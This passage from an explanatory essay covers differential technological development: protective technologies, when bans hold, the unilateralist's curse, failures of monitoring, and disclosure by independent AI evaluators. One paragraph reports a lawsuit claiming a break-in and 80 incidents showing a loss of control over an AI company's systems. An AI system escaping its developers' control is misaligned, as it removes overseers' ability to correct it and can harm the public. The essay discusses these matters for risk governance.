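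It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles, which might make a country more willing to strike first because it would no longer fear retaliation. Vaccines could help an attacker that had already vaccinated its own side. Nielsen still thinks vaccines reduce risk overall, and he recommends that independent people regularly reassess each case.

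Some critics of Bostrom's urn argue that no technology is dangerous in every setting, and that the danger comes only from the order in which technologies arrive. They say that if every danger has an antidote, faster progress on all fronts is safer than careful selection, because the antidote is more likely to arrive in time. They add that clumsy restrictions may delay the antidote as much as the danger.

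Monitors should track the price and spread of both threats and defences, because a defence also has to become good enough and cheap enough before it protects people. An attacker may need to release an organism only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. A defence that costs far more than the attack may never reach everyone. If a new disease and its vaccine were invented on the same day, people would still be in danger until the vaccine was cheap and widely available.

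### When a ban can hold

Delaying a technology may require a ban. Sandberg found that bans hold best when a technology is hard to hide, when few people want it, or when one body is in charge. Restrictions on cloning humans have held mostly because demand is very low. Governments failed to keep the basics of nuclear weapons secret, but they could control the materials and the processing plants. Even so, Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than law to limit the number of nuclear states.

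A ban can fail when demand is strong or when many regulators and developers are involved. Recreational drugs, for example, remain widespread after decades of enforcement.

Restricting research is easier than restricting use, because researchers usually work in the open and need funding and a good reputation, while criminals already break the law. But restricting funding can fail to stop research. In 1996 the US government stopped paying for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders and some states kept the field going.

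A falling price weakens a ban by making the technology easier to hide. Suppose a ban can hold only while a technology costs at least $10 million, and a treaty takes five years to negotiate. If the price halves every year, negotiations have to start while the technology still costs $320 million, when the danger may seem remote.

Restraint becomes harder as the number of actors grows, even if they all mean well. If ten laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps defence, because a good project can go ahead even if most funders wrongly turn it down.

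An imperfect ban can be worth having. Nielsen compares it to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still useful. Even for a self-spreading organism, a ban that delayed the first breach by ten years could give people time to prepare.

### Ways that monitoring can fail

Monitors can keep tracking a measure that is no longer very informative, such as a test that every new model passes. Incident counts can also be misleading. The World Internet Conference cites a database in which media reports of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, but warns that changes in press coverage or collection methods could affect these totals. A good plan therefore sets a date to check whether each measure still predicts the harm.

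Secret work is harder to monitor, especially work on inventions. A price index can't detect a project that sells nothing, and evaluators at one company learn nothing about a rival that won't let them in. Watching specialised suppliers may help. For example, the Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has used that position to restrict sales to China. Several people in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is very hard to copy. Monitors could track ASML's customers much more easily than every chip factory.

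When thousands of people can make a technology at home, the only way to monitor where it might appear is to monitor those people. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default because governments can also use it for tyranny. The risk from surveillance is another reason to act while only a few places can make the technology.

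People can also fail to act on a warning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect a company's decisions. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, the company had plenty of warnings. Governments are often no better prepared. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

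To avoid this, a plan can name in advance who must act, what they must do and how soon. For the $80,000 alarm, the plan might require a named agency to order the defence within three months unless it publishes its reasons for waiting. Without a deadline, the agency could spend most of the three years deciding whether the alarm was genuine.

A public warning also reaches people who want to do harm. If a government announces which method has just made a weapon affordable, it may save an attacker months of searching. Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for letting evaluators see information that it doesn't publish. The evaluators can then report their conclusions and reasoning without revealing all the details.

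But the company's commercial secrets can overlap with what the public needs to know. In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, although it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major cuts.

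A reasonable compromise is to give the details first to the people who can fix the problem and publish the conclusion by a fixed date. That date should come before the danger is likely to spread, because hospitals, cities and laboratories also need time to protect themselves.
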